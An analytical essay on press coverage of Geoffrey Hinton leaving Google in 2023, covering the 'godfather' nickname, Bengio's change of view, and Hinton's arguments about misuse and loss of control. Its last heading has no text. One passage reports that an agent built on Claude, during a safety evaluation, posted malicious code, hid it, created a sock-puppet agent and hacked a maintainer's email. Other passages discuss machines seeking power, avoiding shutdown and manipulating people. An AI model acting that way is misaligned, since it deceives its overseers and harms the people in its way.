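# How the Guardian reported Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023

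## What happened and what the Guardian published

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had left Google after ten years so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, ran its own report the next day and a long interview with Hinton later that week. The Observer, then its Sunday sister paper, also covered the subject.

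A neural network is a computer system that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. In the 1980s Hinton helped show that such a network could learn complicated patterns through a method called backpropagation. In *T for Transformer*, published in the London Review of Books, Paul Taylor explained that an error at the network's output leads to corrections that travel backwards through the layers, connection by connection. The networks of that time had three or four layers and could handle data with ten or twenty features, whereas a photograph has millions. Taylor thinks the most important fact about Hinton's career may be that he helped keep the field alive for the next thirty years, until there was enough data and computing power to build deeper networks.

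That point came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that won a leading image-recognition contest. Google bought their company the following year for $44 million (Fortune, 2023), and from then on Hinton divided his time between Google and the university. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered networks.

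Hinton left Google at a time of unease about AI. In November 2022 OpenAI, where Sutskever was by then chief scientist, had released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, added a similar chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and in March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published what became known as the pause letter. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

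Newspapers were changing their tone as well. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), a study of news stories from before and after the chatbot's release, found that the language of warning took up a much larger share of coverage afterwards. It also found that journalists wrote more often about "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what the danger was.

Hinton did not sign the pause letter, and his statements about a pause that week are hard to reconcile. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said he expected AI to bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term, "so I don't think we should stop developing this stuff". He added that if everybody in the United States stopped, China would get a big lead. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview with Ben Lazarus (2023) for the Spectator, a British weekly, he said he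 saw no chance whatsoever of a pause. Yet he had told the New York Times that scientists should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. Perhaps he thought a pause was desirable but unachievable, which would explain his remarks about China but not fully what he told the BBC about benefits. Only the New York Times interview supports the view that he was a late supporter of the letter.

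### The resignation and the correction

Accounts of the dates differ slightly. According to Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, Hinton told Google of his decision to leave in March. The Decoder (2023), a technology news site, reported that he quit in April, and CNN reported on 1 May that he had left the week before. The discrepancy matters little, but the resignation was already settled when Cade Metz broke the story in the New York Times.

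In Metz's article, Hinton said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year. Then Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing, Google began to worry about its search business, and the two companies entered a race that he said might be impossible to stop. The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a round-up of the coverage, included both the praise and the concern about the race. Fortune's same-day account repeated the praise but left out that it applied only until the previous year, so Hinton appeared to have no criticism of Google.

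Many other people at first assumed the departure was a criticism of Google, according to a columnist for the IET, the British engineering institution. In a Twitter message the same day, which Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduced in full, Hinton objected that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". The IET's columnist contrasted his case with that of Timnit Gebru, the AI ethics researcher whom Google dismissed in 2020.

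Lazarus met Hinton at his house in north London ten minutes after the New York Times published, and Hinton gave him three reasons for leaving. At 75, Hinton said, he was finding the technical work harder because it meant holding all sorts of fine details in his head. He wanted to say good things about Google and thought people would believe them more readily once he had left. He also argued that employees censor themselves even when their company gives them no instructions about what they may say.

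Hinton's age deserves more weight as a reason for his departure than most headlines gave it. "I'm 75, so it's time to retire," he told the BBC. He had worked for Google only part-time, and a man his age leaving a part-time job is not much of a story by itself. The Guardian and many others used the formula "quits Google and warns", which made his retirement look like a consequence of his alarm. That was partly true, because Hinton did want the freedom to talk. But he made clear on Twitter that he had not left over anything Google had done.

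The correction seems to have withdrawn only the motive, not the criticism. Hinton told Lazarus that Google had held back its chatbots for years while it led the field, and that it had "no choice" about releasing them once Microsoft had OpenAI's technology. He was cooler when he spoke to the Guardian, saying that Google was behaving "as responsibly as you could expect it to do" in a capitalist system, but that its legal duty was to its shareholders and not to people in general. He praised the managers but distrusted the incentives they work under.

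### From news report to magazine

The Guardian's first piece was a news report on 2 May by Josh Taylor, a reporter in Australia, and Alex Hern, the paper's UK technology editor. It appeared in print on 3 May. That day Hinton spoke at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference. MIT Sloan reported that he told the audience, "I'm sounding the alarm, saying we have to worry about this."

By then Hern had spoken to Hinton. The first result was a short news story, *Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and White House seeking my help, says 'godfather of AI'*, which other outlets were retelling by the morning of 4 May. Writing for Fortune, Royle (2023) reported in *'Godfather of A.I.' says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* Hinton's estimate that he had been getting a new request to talk every two minutes. Royle and The Decoder both attribute the account of the approaches from Sanders, Musk and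 the White House to Hinton alone, so the story rests on his word. There is no particular reason to doubt it. On the day Royle's article appeared, the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were due at the White House to discuss the safety of their AI products, so officials there were plainly thinking about the subject.

Hern's story added Hinton's political views. Hinton called himself a socialist and objected to private ownership of the media and of "the means of computation". He expected to disagree with the US government over national security, because he thought the defence department would consider itself the only safe pair of hands, though the US was the only country that had used nuclear weapons. He had no programme to offer the people who were calling him. "I'm not a policy guy," he said, and he wished there were a remedy as simple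 as the one for climate change, which is to stop burning carbon. The Decoder updated its original article with the new material. The Guardian's story does change the picture, because it reported Hinton's views on who should own the machines, while the New York Times had presented him as a scientist with regrets.

Hern's full interview followed on 5 May under the headline *'We've discovered the secret of immortality. The bad news is it's not for us'*. It was the paper's most substantial piece on Hinton that month, and it gave him room to explain why he had come to think digital systems might surpass the brain. Hinton's departure also led to an essay in the Observer and a podcast, and the Guardian Weekly, the group's international magazine, covered the subject in its 12 May issue.

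### The report of 2 May

Taylor and Hern wrote their news report before the Guardian had its own interview with Hinton, and they quoted what he had told the New York Times and the BBC. They credited the New York Times with breaking the story and named the outlet for each quotation. Using other outlets' interviews is ordinary practice the day after a rival's scoop, but relying on them meant the reporters could not ask Hinton how likely he thought the worst outcome was, or how he reconciled his warning with his doubts about a pause.

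The Guardian also reported Musk's complaint that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, had not taken AI safety seriously enough. Valérie Pisano, chief executive of Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, criticised developers for releasing systems first and fixing them afterwards, which she thought no other industry would get away with. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, advised people to treat any audio or video they come across online as a possible fake. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked Hinton in a statement and repeated that the company remained "committed to a responsible approach to AI".

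None of the four disputes the existential risk, that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Musk shares the worry. Pisano was talking about how companies behave and Walsh about forgery, so neither quotation bears on whether machines might escape human control. Dean, who spoke for Google, the company with the most obvious interest in reassuring people, did not address the risk. A reader could easily have finished the article believing that experts agreed with Hinton, or at least that no respected figure objected.

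The Guardian could have prevented this with one sentence. The Decoder's article of 1 May, also a summary of the New York Times interview, noted that LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought human-like AI would need fundamentally different designs from the ones Hinton had in mind. They disagreed with him about the technology more than about the danger, but readers could at least see that LeCun, one of the two men who shared Hinton's Turing award, had different expectations. The BBC left out such views too. Its only outside commentator on Hinton's announcement was Matt Clifford, chairman of a British government research agency, who said it showed how fast AI was advancing and called for urgent investment in safety.

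The Guardian revised the report after publishing it. An early headline was about the dangers of "machine learning", and the page's web address still contains those words. The later headline reads *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton quits Google and warns over dangers of misinformation*, and the later version adds "existential risk" to the list of Hinton's concerns in the first sentence.

The new headline is better in one respect, because misinformation is a definite harm. The phrase "dangers of machine learning" gives no hint of what might go wrong, and machine learning also filters spam and recommends films. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found this kind of free-floating danger spreading through the press. But misinformation was also the least surprising thing on Hinton's list. He told Lazarus that he had worried for some time about "bad actors", people or governments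 who would use AI deliberately to do harm, and he gave the example of Vladimir Putin spreading fake news. Until recently, he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to humanity as a whole. The Guardian put this change of mind, which made his departure worth reporting, in the first sentence, and used the headline, which is all that many people read, for a fear he had held for years.

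## The "godfather of AI" label and Yoshua Bengio's similar turn

In its report of 2 May the Guardian introduced Hinton as the man "often touted as the godfather of AI", a nickname many other outlets used that week. The description is loose, because AI is older than Hinton's career and for decades most of its researchers tried to build intelligence out of logical rules and symbols, an approach he rejected. He helped to found the branch that works with neural networks. According to a New Statesman article on Hinton, Bengio and LeCun (2023), that branch was once so far out of favour that people did not even think of it as AI.

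When the podcaster Steven Bartlett asked Hinton in 2025 why people call him the godfather, he answered that not many people had believed neural networks could work (The Singju Post, 2025). He seems to take the name as a reward for persistence. He has also said he gets too much credit for backpropagation, because others had invented versions of it independently.

The nickname was in print by March 2019, when the three men won the Turing award. ACM (2019), the computing society that gives the prize, headed its announcement "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution". Bloomberg's story ran on one site as *Three 'Godfathers of Deep Learning' Selected for Turing Award* and on another, with the same text, as *Canadian artificial intelligence 'godfathers' win Turing Award* (2019). The second headline is broader, since deep learning is only one technique within AI. Pringle (2023) wrote in Fortune's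 *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* that the trio earned the name by winning the prize, but it is probably a little older. The day after the announcement, ict.az's *'Godfathers of AI' honored with Turing Award, the Nobel Prize of computing* (2019) already described it as a name that people sometimes used. It is unclear who coined it.

### What the nickname does

The label tells readers who Hinton is. Taylor observed that headline writers had to explain briefly why his departure mattered, and the Guardian "went with 'the Godfather of AI'". That was reasonable, because few of the millions of people who had tried ChatGPT had heard of Hinton, and "pioneer of backpropagation" would not have helped them. The words "often touted as" also let the Guardian report the title without vouching for it, much as DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) used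 "often dubbed". The Guardian's later description of him as one of three godfathers is better, because it tells readers that he has equals. The University of Toronto, where Hinton taught for decades, also used the name, calling its film about him *The Godfather in Conversation*.

The nickname also lends him authority, which readers need to treat more carefully. Hinton has worked on neural networks for some fifty years, and his expertise bears directly on how they learn and why two copies of a program can share knowledge faster than two people can. It is much weaker evidence about when machines will overtake people, or whether they would then take control, since nobody has seen either happen.

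Hinton has a poor record of predicting the pace of AI. The New Statesman reminded him that in 2015 he had suggested AI would not match the brain until at least 2070. Bengio told the same magazine he had expected it to take decades for machines to pass the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by its conversation. Inventing the technology did not enable either man to foresee how fast it would advance. Both expected slower progress, so their errors give no reason to think the danger is distant.

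LeCun, who shares the Turing award and the nickname with Hinton, called a takeover by AI "very, very low-probability". Anyone who believes Hinton because of the award has to explain why it should not count for LeCun as well.

Hinton claimed less authority than the nickname implied. He had already told the Guardian that policy was not his field, and later that month he told an audience in Cambridge that he had decided to "shout fire" without knowing "which way to run". At home in London, he told the New Statesman that he was not confident about any of his conclusions, only that there was "not nothing to worry about", but he also said, "My intuition is: we're toast." According to the magazine, he learned to trust his intuition during the decades when other researchers ignored his ideas. That is understandable, but he was proved right about whether neural networks could learn, which experiments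 could settle, and this does not show that his intuition about the fate of humanity is equally good.

Hinton has no special standing on policy, and his advice on it, which may be good, comes from his politics. He told Eleanor Shawcross, who ran the British prime minister's policy unit, that the government should tax companies' productivity gains from AI, and suggested that she might not mention to her boss that this was called socialism.

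### How much did he regret?

The nickname "godfather" invites the old story of a man who fears what he helped to create. Ricker's headline at the Verge, *'Godfather of AI' quits Google with regrets and fears*, combined the nickname with the regret. The regret came from the New York Times, where Metz wrote that a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work. Metz was paraphrasing Hinton, who was quoted as saying that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." The paraphrase was fair, because people do not usually look for an excuse unless something is bothering them.

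The Guardian kept the qualification, writing that Hinton "in part regrets his contribution to the field", and called his life's work only a contribution. Two later reports left out "in part". Four weeks later, the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* said that Hinton had retired "saying he regretted his work". The Daily Beast wrote of "his regret over his life's work" in October 2024, when Hinton shared the Nobel prize in physics.

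Hinton has since tried to correct this. He told Computerworld that he had conceded only slight regrets. Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024) reports that, on the day of the announcement, he distinguished two kinds of regret: guilt over doing something you knew was wrong, and sorrow over something that may not turn out well but that you would do again in the same circumstances. He said his was the second kind. That December he said he wished he had thought about safety earlier, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). A year later he was still making the same distinction, saying in an interview quoted by Sun (2025) that he had expected AI to be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks".

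Hinton is a little too kind to himself in that last remark. In 2015 he had told the New Yorker that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. When the New Statesman asked why this had not alarmed him at the time, he said that people care much more about what will happen in their children's lifetime. So he knew about the risk but thought it was remote. Taylor recalls somebody asking Hinton about the social consequences of his work, and Hinton replying that he would have done it anyway because the joy of discovery was too sweet. Taylor took this as a mild rebuke to the questioner, meaning that society should not count on individual scientists to protect it. "Regret" is accurate if it means that Hinton is sorry about where things may be going, but many readers of those headlines will have understood it as a confession, which he never made.

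### Naughton's essay

The Observer columnist John Naughton avoided the nickname in the opening of his essay on the resignation, which the Guardian Weekly reprinted on 12 May. Naughton (2023), in *Careful what you wish for*, introduced Hinton as "an eminent, elderly British scientist" who had "lobbed a grenade" into an anthill of researchers and companies obsessed with AI. He correctly gave the reason for the departure, but the grenade suggests an attack on the industry, and Hinton had already denied leaving to criticise Google. The introduction above the reprint called him a "Google guru" whose "life's work" was machine learning, which also implied a creator and his creation, though less strongly than the nickname.

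Naughton focused mainly on the industry. In the text printed by The Guardian Weekly (2023), he argued that technology companies are prone to bouts of madness. In his account, the previous one was the craze for cryptocurrencies and "Web3", a proposed new internet built around them, which the critic Molly White had called "an enormous grift". The next was generative AI, meaning chatbots and other systems that produce text or images. He described the pause letter's signatories as alarmed about a rush towards a "machine-driven dystopia".

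Critics of Web3 thought it was largely worthless, whereas Hinton feared AI because it worked better than he had expected. Both complaints can be true of an industry, since investors may invest recklessly in a powerful technology, as they did with railways. But comparing generative AI to crypto gives readers little reason to worry about Hinton's warning, and is not very helpful to those who believe him. Naughton gave the resignation a commercial setting that the news reports mostly lacked, but in doing so he somewhat weakened Hinton's message.

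### Bengio changes his mind

The BBC called Bengio the second of the three godfathers to voice concerns. If anything, he was ahead of Hinton that spring. He signed the pause letter in March, and on 17 April *A father of AI looks on from Montreal, sick with worry* (Patriquin, 2023) described his fears in the Canadian publication The Logic, two weeks before the New York Times broke the news about Hinton. Hinton had been privately alarmed since at least February, when he emailed Roger Grosse, a colleague at Toronto, that there was a good chance of AI "ending humanity in the next 20 years". Bengio had no comparable departure to report. He was the only one of the three who had not taken a job with a technology giant, as Fortune (2023) noted on 3 May, though he had advised Microsoft. The Guardian's report of 2 May quoted Pisano, the head of Bengio's institute, but not Bengio himself, a second Turing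 laureate with similar worries.

Bengio's change of view was at least as sharp as Hinton's. In a 2017 TED talk he had urged his audience to "set aside your fears" about AI. He explained what had happened since in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he published on his website in August 2023. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and followed its argument that AI might pursue aims its makers never intended. But he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he kept feeling good about his work.

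When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing, probably through more computing power and data without a basic change in design. Since he was working on a method to improve such reasoning, he concluded that the remaining gap might close quickly. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between five and twenty years, with 90% confidence.

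The more immediate reason he gave for signing the pause letter was that bad actors could turn a harmless-looking language model to malicious ends with clever instructions or a little extra training, at almost no cost and without much skill. He was also worried about the race between the companies, which he called "unhealthy" in remarks to the Financial Times in May that Fortune (2023) repeated.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were building the systems in question. LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio. The statement did not call for a pause or any particular law, so Hinton could sign it although he had not signed the pause letter.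 The two men's signatures are good evidence that they agreed about the danger, but little evidence of whether they agreed on a remedy. The BBC blurred this distinction when it reported that Hinton had "signed the same warnings" as Bengio, who had also signed the pause letter.

### The "lost" headline

The BBC published that article on 31 May, under a headline that described Bengio as feeling "lost" over his life's work. Within hours Pringle, writing for Fortune, had changed "lost" to "regrets". She also wrote that all three godfathers were warning the industry to slow down, although she explained later in the article that LeCun rejected any delay.

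In August, Bengio wrote that the headline was "a statement I never made", to the BBC or anyone else. He had said the situation was emotionally challenging for people who, like him, had built their career and identity around doing something useful for society. He meant that he was reconsidering whether his research still matched his values.

His denial is hard to reconcile with the article, which from its first version quoted him directly as saying "You could say I feel lost", followed by a remark about having to keep going. Perhaps the interviewer offered the word and Bengio half accepted it, as people often do when they say "you could say". He may then have forgotten it, or not considered it his own statement. Only the full recording could settle this. Even if the quotation is exact, the words "over life's work" are the BBC's, and he had gone straight on to talk about engaging and encouraging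 others. The BBC revised the article several times but still had the same headline two weeks later.

The headline also drew attention away from the most useful part of the interview. Bengio wanted companies that build powerful AI to register with governments, which would audit them as they audit makers of aircraft and medicines. He also wanted ethical training and certification for people who work on such systems. His views on policy deserved more attention than Hinton's because he had helped to start the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, in 2017, and later led an international working group on the subject.

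Bengio has since become more of a campaigner. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit with $30 million in funding, to build AI that does not act on its own and can help check the safety of systems that do. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an update of an October 2025 Fortune story, reported that he expected major risks within five to ten years, possibly sooner. He argued that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

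Bengio had made a similar case in his 2023 essay, using an example from nuclear physics. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% and thought the cautious course was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. Bengio sides with Szilard when there are decisions to make. People can accept that reasoning without trusting a godfather's forecast, which is an advantage over the argument from authority. But the reasoning does not settle how much a government should give up to remove a 1% risk, and LeCun could accept the principle and still think the danger is easy to prevent.

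## What Hinton warned about: misuse and machines more intelligent than people

Hinton gave two separate warnings in May 2023, and headlines often combined them. He feared that people would use AI to deceive or kill one another. He also feared that machines would become more intelligent than people and escape human control, which could happen even if everybody involved meant well. The Guardian's report of 2 May mentioned both fears in its opening sentence, along with a worry about jobs, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for degrees of the same danger.

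The remedies for misuse and for loss of control are different and may even conflict. A chatbot used to flood an election with lies is doing exactly what its user asked, whereas a machine that has escaped control does things nobody asked for. If engineers learned to make AI perfectly obedient, they would solve the problem of control but also give dictators a better tool.

### Misuse and jobs

Hinton told the New York Times, in remarks that ThePrint repeated, that convincing false images and text could leave people unable to "know what is true anymore". He found it "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from using the technology. His other examples that week included spambots that write persuasive messages and authoritarian leaders who manipulate their voters. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown also reported his remark at the EmTech conference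 about people who want to build "robot soldiers".

Most of the misuse Hinton warned about does not require a machine more intelligent than a person. The chatbots of 2023 could already write fluent lies, so he had much better evidence for this warning than for the one about more intelligent machines. Propagandists have always been able to hire writers, though, and AI mainly lowered the cost. Hinton did not try to answer whether cheaper lies change many more votes.

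Hinton's worry about jobs is separate from his warnings about misuse and about machines more intelligent than people, because an employer who replaces clerks with software is not a bad actor in his sense, and the software is under control. Job losses also come from the same ability as AI's benefits. Hinton told Lazarus that AI would help anywhere people use intelligence, and he imagined a doctor who had seen 100 million patients, including dozens with a condition most doctors never see. He added, with a smile, that AI would be especially good at "not very acute intelligence like law".

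Hinton himself partly blurred the two warnings, and a reporter on deadline could hardly be expected to separate them. When the BBC asked what he meant by bad actors, he described a "nightmare scenario" in which Putin gave robots the ability to create their own sub-goals, and the robots arrived at "I need to get more power". In that scenario, a dictator's misuse of the technology leads to robots that nobody controls, including him. The two dangers are also connected because a reckless government might build what a careful laboratory had refused to.

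### How copies pool what they learn

*We've discovered the secret of immortality* (Hern, 2023) gave the fullest account of Hinton's argument about control. Hinton reasoned that digital systems can share knowledge in a way brains cannot, so they may turn out to be the better kind of intelligence, and sooner than he had expected. He knew of no case in which the less intelligent control the more intelligent, and he thought competition would prevent any one company from holding back. Each of these steps could be wrong independently of the others.

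Hinton had spent fifty years building computer models to understand how people learn. He told Hern that when he tried to work out how a brain could run the algorithm behind the latest models, he decided "that maybe it can't". Every brain is a bit different, so people have to learn by mimicking each other, which he called "very inefficient". He told the BBC that identical copies of a program are like 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

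A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are the strengths of its connections. Suppose engineers run 10,000 copies of one network and give each copy a different book. Each copy calculates how to change every weight to predict the words of its own book a little better. The engineers then average the changes for each weight and apply the result to every copy. If there were only three copies, for example, and they calculated changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04 for a weight of 0.50, the average would be +0.02 and the engineers would set that weight to 0.52 in all three. After the update, all 10,000 copies are identical again, and each has learned something from all the books. A person who read one book a week would need about 192 years to read that many.

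This works only because a given connection does the same job in every copy. Connections in two brains don't match in this way, so a physicist cannot copy the strengths of hers into a student's brain. She has to explain quantum mechanics in words, which Hinton called "a long, painful process" at EmTech, according to Brown.

Hinton overstated the point when he said the copies share their knowledge "instantly". Companies pool learning like this while they train a model, but the weights normally stay fixed after release, so a fact that one user tells a chatbot does not become available to the next user. Averaging also weakens a lesson that only one copy has learned. The image of 10,000 people therefore fits training but is rather misleading about how a chatbot behaves afterwards. It does explain how a chatbot can hold so much more knowledge than any one person, which was mostly what Hinton wanted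 to show.

The remark about immortality in the Guardian's headline depends on the same property. Engineers can store the weights and run the same network on another computer if the first one breaks, but nobody can do this with a person's brain after death.

### Is it a better kind of intelligence?

Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than any person but was not as good at reasoning. He told Lazarus that Google's language model PaLM, which could explain why a joke was funny, had changed his mind. Brown reported him saying at EmTech that the models have far fewer connections than a brain, yet hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. He put the brain's connections at about 100 trillion. If a smaller network holds more knowledge, its method of learning may be better than the brain's.

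But the network has also read vastly more than any person could, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that text. The brain was clearly ahead in 2023 at learning from a few examples, and it runs on about 30 watts, an advantage that Hinton pointed out himself. The comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than his view that digital intelligence is "probably much better", perhaps only that it is better at absorbing and sharing large amounts of information. His argument does not need much more than that, because a machine could outwit people even if it needed far more electricity and text than they do.

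### When it might arrive

Hinton had thought there was plenty of time, 30 to 50 years, but he told Hern that he now expected the "crunch time" in the next five to 20 years. He would not rule out "a year or two" or a hundred years. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted on 4 May.

The Guardian's short news story of the same day reported that civilisation might end within 20 years. In the full interview, however, the dates refer to the crunch time, apparently the point at which machines can outthink people, and Hinton thought this might not lead to the end of civilisation. The news story had some basis, since his February email to Grosse had mentioned humanity ending within the same period. But anyone who read only that story missed his mention of a hundred years, and with it most of his uncertainty.

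Hinton himself raised the best objection to his forecast. He told Hern that language models had already been trained on more or less all the documents on the web, and might not get much further without access to people's private data. He thought anyone who felt confident about the future was "crazy". Hern returned to the doubt about data in TechScape, the Guardian's technology newsletter. It was reasonable in 2023, because developers had improved models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, and the web holds a limited amount. Developers have since found other methods, such as training models on problems whose answers a computer can check and on text that other models have written. Models are now far more capable despite the shortage of public text, though nobody could have known they would be when Hinton spoke.

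### Would a more intelligent machine want control?

Hinton told Hern that he could not think of a case in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent, and joked about Joe Biden's election. He asked readers to imagine something as far above people in intelligence as people are above a frog. Yet at the start of that week he had given Lazarus an example, a baby controlling its mother. He said it did not comfort him, because nature has made mothers unable to stand the crying, mothers care about their babies anyway, and the gap in intelligence is fairly small.

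The exception of the mother and baby is more useful than Hinton acknowledged. The baby gets its way because of what the mother wants, so a less intelligent creature can be safe with a more intelligent one that cares about it. Hinton said something close to this in the University of Toronto's film *The Godfather in Conversation*. U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* quotes his hope that machines might care "much more about people than they care about themselves", followed by "But maybe not." He used the mother and baby example again in December 2024, but by November 2026 he was saying only that there are "not many examples in nature", which is more accurate.

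LeCun objects to an earlier step in Hinton's argument. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* quotes Hinton as warning that if machines "want control", people have no chance of keeping it. LeCun sees no reason why machines should want it. He thinks people seek power and fear death because evolution gave them those drives, and that intelligence alone brings neither. Frogs and people both evolved, so comparing them provides little evidence about a machine whose goals an engineer has chosen.

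Hinton argued that a machine could seek power without an innate desire for it. He described to Lazarus a baby in a highchair who drops his spoon, watches his mother pick it up and drops it again. The baby is trying to get control of his mother, Hinton said, because control makes his other goals easier to achieve. People will let machines set their own sub-goals, he argued, because that makes the machines efficient. Such a machine would also learn that control is useful, whatever task its owners had given it. Similar reasoning applies to self-preservation, since a machine cannot finish its task if it is switched off.

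This answers LeCun's point about drives, but LeCun can reply that engineers may also build limits into the goals. The two men would then disagree about whether engineers can specify those limits well enough, and in 2023 neither had much evidence. Hinton's other argument was weaker. He told Lazarus that if several systems as capable as people existed, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, and being nice to humans might not help it. For now, people decide which programs to copy, and they prefer useful ones. Such evolution could start only after machines were copying themselves without permission, when people would already have lost much of their control.

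Some evidence came from *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), which reported an incident that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described to an audience in Toronto. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user to vouch for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email.

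The incident is close to what Hinton's reasoning predicts. The agent deceived a person because the person was an obstacle, and it didn't need an evolved love of power to do that. LeCun could fairly answer that the agent was still pursuing a task people had set, and that cheating on a challenge is far from taking over. The incident is evidence against the idea that machines will stay harmless simply because they have no drives of their own, but it is much weaker evidence about whether better engineering could prevent such behaviour.

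It also bears on why people could not just switch a dangerous machine off. When Lazarus asked about this, Hinton only paraphrased HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He answered the question at EmTech, where he said that machines that had read everything Machiavelli wrote could get people to pull the levers for them. Brown quotes his remark that manipulators can "invade a building in Washington" without going there, and the sock puppets were a small attempt at this kind of remote manipulation.

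### Why one company cannot hold back

Hinton blamed competition rather than Google. Once a competitor releases a product, he told Hern, "there's nothing you can do but do the same." At EmTech he said that it might be rational to stop developing AI, but that it was naive to think this would happen.

By this argument, one company acting alone achieves little, but rules that bind all companies might still work, and Hinton gave a reason to hope for some. He said in the same talk that rival countries would all lose if machines took over, so "we all ought to be able to cooperate on trying to stop it". He offered Hern two precedents, the nuclear standoff of the cold war and the Year 2000 computer bug, which programmers fixed in advance because people had made a big fuss. The bug is a poor comparison, as he partly admitted, because programmers knew how to fix it and nobody made money by leaving it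 in place. The cold war is closer, because enemies did restrain themselves, although they went on building weapons for decades.

Hinton told the BBC in 2023 that development should not stop, but he has since changed his position on this question more than on any other. In November 2026, after interviewing him for Channel 4 News, Kennedy (2026) put him in the "slow it down, fast" camp in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. She found him unconvinced by Anthropic's argument for pressing on in case China gets there first, although he had once made a similar argument himself.

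A month earlier he and Bengio had signed an open letter with hundreds of other scientists. They asked for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and record containment failures, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. The standards would apply to every competitor, so a company that followed them need not fall behind one that did not want to.

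### The coin toss

The most alarming estimate in the Guardian interview is Hern's paraphrase of Hinton. Hern wrote that, for Hinton, the right way to think about the odds of disaster was "closer to a simple coin toss than we might like". The phrase is vague, since it could describe odds of 30%, for example.

The 50% figure appears to come from Hinton's interview with Lazarus. Asked how likely AI was to wipe out billions of people, Hinton said he did not want to give a number. When Lazarus pushed him, he offered what he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal, that if there are two alternatives and you have very little understanding of what is going on, you should say 50%.

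So the 50% expressed ignorance, but the figure depends on how one counts the alternatives. If AI either kills humanity or does not, giving each outcome an equal chance puts the risk of extinction at one half. If AI may kill humanity, rule over it or stay under control, the same rule puts that risk at a third, even though nobody has learned anything new. Hinton presumably meant that nobody knew enough to call the risk small, but "closer to a coin toss" makes this sound like a measurement.

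In December 2024 the Guardian reported that Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. The headline described him as shortening the odds, because his earlier figure was 10%. That change is slight, since the new range starts at 10%. The new figure is also not good evidence of a large fall from the 50% of the coin toss, because the 50% was never an estimate.

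Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, attacked the figure in September 2026 as "not grounded on science" and called all of Hinton's predictions wrong. Huang sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, but he is right that the number didn't come from an experiment or a record of past cases. Hinton replied, in a Guardian interview that Constantin summarised, that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That is a good argument for caution if the true risk is anywhere near 10%, which Huang disputes. The comparison also leaves out what people would give up by not boarding, which for AI includes the medical benefits Hinton expects.

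### The forecasts in late 2026

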